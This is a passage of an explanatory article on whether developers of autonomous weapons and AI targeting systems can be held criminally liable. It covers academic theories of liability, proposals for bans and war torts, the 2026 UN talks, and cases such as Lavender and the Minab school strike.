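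### Did McFarland change his mind?

McFarland returned to the subject in the book *Autonomous weapon systems and the law of armed conflict*. According to its summary, the seventh chapter, *Accountability* (2020), "refutes the suggestion that autonomy would create an 'accountability gap'" that would deprive the law of its normative power. This seems to reverse the position of the 2014 article.

The two positions are compatible, however. The 2014 article is about whether courts can convict developers. The later chapter covers state responsibility, tort law and administrative law as well as criminal trials. It uses a case study to examine how autonomy affects the material and mental elements of a war crime at the International Criminal Court. It also discusses legal reviews of new weapons, which could catch a problem before anyone gets hurt, although the complexity of these weapons makes them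 technically difficult to review. The law could remain effective through these other routes even if courts rarely convicted a developer.

The emphasis has certainly changed. McFarland's book is mainly about humanitarian law, and the earlier objections about peacetime work and the purpose of assistance are not withdrawn in the chapter's summary. The difference also depends on what counts as a gap, because a state may have to pay compensation for an attack even though no court can convict anyone of it.

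McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, focuses on the people operating the weapon, who need enough information about the attack and enough ability to change what the weapon does to meet their legal obligations. If armies followed this advice, operators and commanders would keep more of the control that McFarland and McCormack (2014) expected to pass to developers.

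### Which obstacles remain?

Timing is a bigger problem for some of these theories than for others. Winter concedes that a developer who finishes the software before any common purpose exists can seldom foresee the later crimes. Bo's idea of continuing control eases the problem. Command responsibility would avoid much of it, because a superior's failure to act can occur during the war, but only if the developer still had effective control then.

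| Theory | Work finished before the war | No guilty soldier or officer | Developer foresaw only a risk | Fit with the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third form of joint criminal enterprise | Mostly remains | Remains | Removed, if there is a shared criminal purpose | Not accepted by the court |
| Causation through control over risks | Eased | Removed | Remains | Possible, but only with the full mental element |
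| Digital subordinates | Removed, if control continues | Removed only if software can commit a crime | Removed for military superiors, but mostly remains for civilians | Conflicts with Article 28 |
| Digital co-perpetrators | Eased, if earlier contributions count | Removed only if software can count as a perpetrator | Removed only by going beyond *Katanga* | Conflicts with the need for a group with a criminal purpose |

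None of these theories would allow the International Criminal Court, under its present law, to convict a careless developer who worked in good faith on a lawful weapon. *Accountability in Autonomous Combat* (Vuletić, 2025) proposes a new crime for such cases, Negligent Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems. It would cover people who design a weapon as well as those who deploy it, if their negligence causes unlawful harm or a substantial risk of it. A programmer who skipped an obviously necessary test could then be guilty even if the soldiers had done nothing wrong. A negligence conviction would also describe the programmer's fault more accurately than a conviction for attacking civilians.

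## How has the accountability gap shaped the debate on regulation?

Vuletić responds to the difficulty of convicting anyone by proposing a new crime of negligence. Others want to ban the weapons, make states pay for the harm, or regulate how engineers design the weapons. Some doubt that the difficulty is unique to machines.

### A reason for a ban

In April 2015 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic published *Mind the Gap: The Lack of Accountability for Killer Robots*. The report has the same main title as McFarland and McCormack's 2014 article but does not cite it. McFarland and McCormack ask whether developers can be held liable for war crimes under existing law, and suggest amendments where they cannot. Human Rights Watch considers everyone who might be held responsible for an unlawful killing and finds serious obstacles in every case. It concludes that states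 should prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control.

The report's discussion of criminal law deals mainly with operators and commanders, and a footnote extends its analysis of direct responsibility to programmers and manufacturers. It adds that developers may understand less than the military about the situations in which a weapon will be used, which makes it harder to prove they intended an unlawful attack. Even if someone did intend one, the operator and the programmer could each blame the other.

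The report also points out that a commander who had no warning of a problem is not liable for the first unlawful attack. A court can try a soldier who commits a crime, but if a machine does the same thing, there may be nobody to try until the commander has been warned. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's mistake would count as a warning about every robot with the same software. The answer seems clearer for developers, because a company that learns its drone has mistaken a combine harvester for a tank also learns that the rest of the fleet could make the same mistake.

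Civil suits offer little help, at least in the United States. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. US courts held that the victims' families could sue neither the government nor the maker of the air-defence weapon, because the law exempts combat activities. Contractors have a second defence if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the contractor did not hide a known danger. A company that concealed its drone's error rate from the army would lose that defence, but it could still rely on the combat exemption.

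Human Rights Watch rejects a no-fault compensation fund for victims as a substitute for accountability, because it would pay people without blaming anyone. It also doubts that states would keep to rules allowing the weapons only where there are no civilians. Even generally responsible armies used cluster munitions widely in populated areas, though supporters of those weapons used to argue that armies could fire them lawfully at a target in an empty desert.

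The case for a ban depends on the view that somebody must be personally punishable for each unlawful killing. According to the report, holding the state that used the weapon responsible would be relatively easy, but not enough.

### Making states pay

Crootof also expects that criminal law will hold no one responsible for some accidents, but thinks a ban is unlikely to succeed and could do harm, since autonomous weapons may prove more humane than soldiers. Crootof proposes "war torts", serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state would be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

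A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which accidentally injured large numbers of strangers and led courts to develop modern tort law. Criminal law suits conduct that society wants to stop altogether, while tort law allows a useful but dangerous activity to continue and makes whoever engages in it pay for the damage.

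Holding states liable for war torts would avoid most of the obstacles that McFarland and McCormack describe. The family of a farmer killed by a tank-hunting drone would claim against the state that sent it, and would not have to find out which engineer set the confidence threshold or what that engineer knew. Because a war tort is a wrong, a finding against the state would also place some blame on it, which compensation from a no-fault fund would not.

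The outcome is less clear if the army had taken every feasible precaution. A reasonable mistake may not violate humanitarian law, and then there would be no war tort unless states agreed to pay for accidents as well. States have been reluctant to accept such arrangements. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. The effect on developers would be indirect, since a government that expected to pay for a drone's mistakes would have a reason to demand better testing or a contract that made the company share the cost.

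### Mistakes that nobody is punished for

McDougall objects to using the accountability gap to decide whether a weapon is lawful. On this view, the first question is whether armies can use the weapon in compliance with humanitarian law. If they can, but criminal law proves inadequate, states can amend it.

The reasoning is sound, but amendment would be slow. Seven-eighths of the member states must ratify most changes to the Rome Statute's general rules, including changes to the mental element in Article 30. The United States, Russia, India and Israel are not members. A state that fields autonomous weapons while waiting for such an amendment accepts that there will be no one to prosecute for the harm done to some victims.

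Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, makes a more fundamental objection in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He compares machines' errors with soldiers' errors, which also often go unpunished. The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter, and no one was prosecuted. If an autonomous gun had made the same mistake, the victims' families would have been no worse off in a criminal court. Human Rights Watch is right that a court can try a soldier who commits a crime, but an honest mistake usually isn't a crime. A machine's mistakes should be compared with a person's mistakes, and much of the accountability gap already existed for those.

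Marta Bo published a reply to Heller in 2025. Bo's earlier work on programmers' control suggests one reason to resist comparing a drone's engineers to the officers on the Vincennes, since programmers can prevent some errors long before an attack. The officers had minutes to decide, while the engineers have months, along with test results showing how often the drone goes wrong. A fault they leave in place may also recur in every copy. Their carelessness is therefore easier to criticise, but that does not make it a war crime.

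A better argument for regulating engineers' work in advance is that a regulator would not have to prove the elements of a war crime. Asaf Lubin (2025) would regulate design choices made in peacetime. A rule requiring a company to test its classifier and record the results would apply whether or not a war had started, so a regulator would not need to show a nexus to an armed conflict. The regulator also would not have to prove that anyone meant to kill civilians.

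Military procurement is one place to apply such rules. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute at the March 2026 talks on autonomous weapons. The briefing's summary describes procurement as the stage when armies specify how people and machines will interact, review weapons for legality and check that they work.

### What states have agreed

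The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2018 its expert group agreed that accountability for "developing, deploying and using" emerging weapons must be ensured under applicable international law. The guiding principles states endorsed in 2019 add that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. In 2023 the group concluded that states must comply with their legal obligations throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

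These statements include the developer's stage of the work but do not say who is accountable for it, or how. The group spent the next three years on a more detailed text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of that December, comes closer to the developer in several places:

- Individuals, as well as states, remain responsible for their "decisions with regard to LAWS", meaning lethal autonomous weapon systems, across the whole life cycle.
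- States must take appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction.
- States should review a weapon's legality during development, test it in realistic simulations, reduce bias in its data and review any major change to how it selects targets.
- States "shall refrain from manufacturing" weapons that armies cannot use lawfully.

The first provision could cover developers, since an engineer is an individual who makes decisions about such weapons. But it makes them responsible only "in accordance with applicable international law", so it does not remove the obstacles in the Rome Statute. The provisions on testing and data describe work that developers would do, but they make states responsible for ensuring it is done, and the word "should" makes this weaker than an obligation.

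In September 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph from the draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, records Austria's delegate saying that the paragraph covered "manufacturing and other issues". It apparently contained the duty not to manufacture unlawful weapons. In den Bosch explained that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

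On the last day, the United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI, according to a Washington Post story summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). A fuller summary from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), adds that their diplomats had the group delete a requirement for the weapons to work predictably and reliably. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Losing the reliability requirement matters for developers because making a weapon reliable is largely their job.

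The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Robert in den Bosch described the report's sections on human judgement and control, on reducing risks at different stages of a weapon's life, and on responsibility and accountability. The report is not a treaty, so it cannot impose new legal duties on developers or anyone else. Türkiye wanted to rule out even an indirect effect. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require anyone to share source code or training data.

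In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered the report weaker than the progress in the talks deserved, but sufficient to begin negotiating a treaty. Whether to begin was a decision for the Review Conference in Geneva in November. Lex International, a philanthropic group quoted in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), said that Brazil, Ireland and Norway led the push for negotiations, while the United States, Russia, India and Israel were among the main opponents. Russia argued that humanitarian law already applies in full and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions.

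Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank during the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty. Supporters first gave up the promise of a binding protocol. By 3:30 in the morning they had also given up the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which Russia had reportedly objected to.

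States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) that the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. A rule under this convention requiring states to supervise weapon developers is therefore at least two years away, and any member could block it.

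The accountability gap has influenced these texts mainly by prompting governments to repeat that people remain responsible. Campaigners doubt this will achieve much. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the principle but told delegates that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapons.

### Lavender, Gospel and the school in Minab

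Recent wars have raised the question mostly through decision-support systems. These fall outside the definition in the UN draft because a person still decides on the attack. That person is the obvious defendant in law, but the developer may have shaped much of the decision.

Israel has used two such systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender identifies people as suspected militants. In *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, Yuval Abraham reported that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. Intelligence officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army disputed this account, saying its systems only help analysts, who must check each target independently.

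If the officers' account is right, the human decision was often little more than a formality, and the people who trained and tuned Lavender had considerable control over who was attacked. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. But the officers who approved attacks knew about the errors too, and knew how little checking they had done. A prosecutor would have a much easier case against them, or against the commanders who set the procedure, than against an engineer. If a court convicted an officer, that would at least establish a principal crime that a developer could have assisted.

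A strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces were using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article of November 2026, describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which Outlook India published in September, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

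Who might be at fault depends on which explanation is right. Outdated intelligence would be a failure by whoever maintained the information about the target. If warnings were ignored, investigators would look at the officers who received them. Too much reliance on AI might be the users' fault, or the developers' if the software made doubtful targets look more certain than they were. None of this would prove a war crime by itself, because everyone involved may have believed that the building was a military target and so not intended to attack a school.

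The case also shows how little a developer may know about a particular attack. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. In June, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. A company whose general-purpose model runs inside another company's classified system may not have the kind of knowledge that the prosecution proved Bruno Tesch had.

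No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged a developer with a war crime over Lavender, Maven or any autonomous weapon. This does not show that the obstacles McFarland and McCormack identified would defeat such a case, because a lack of jurisdiction could stop a prosecutor first. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member, so it could in principle investigate the people who built Lavender. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member, so the court could examine the Minab strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral.
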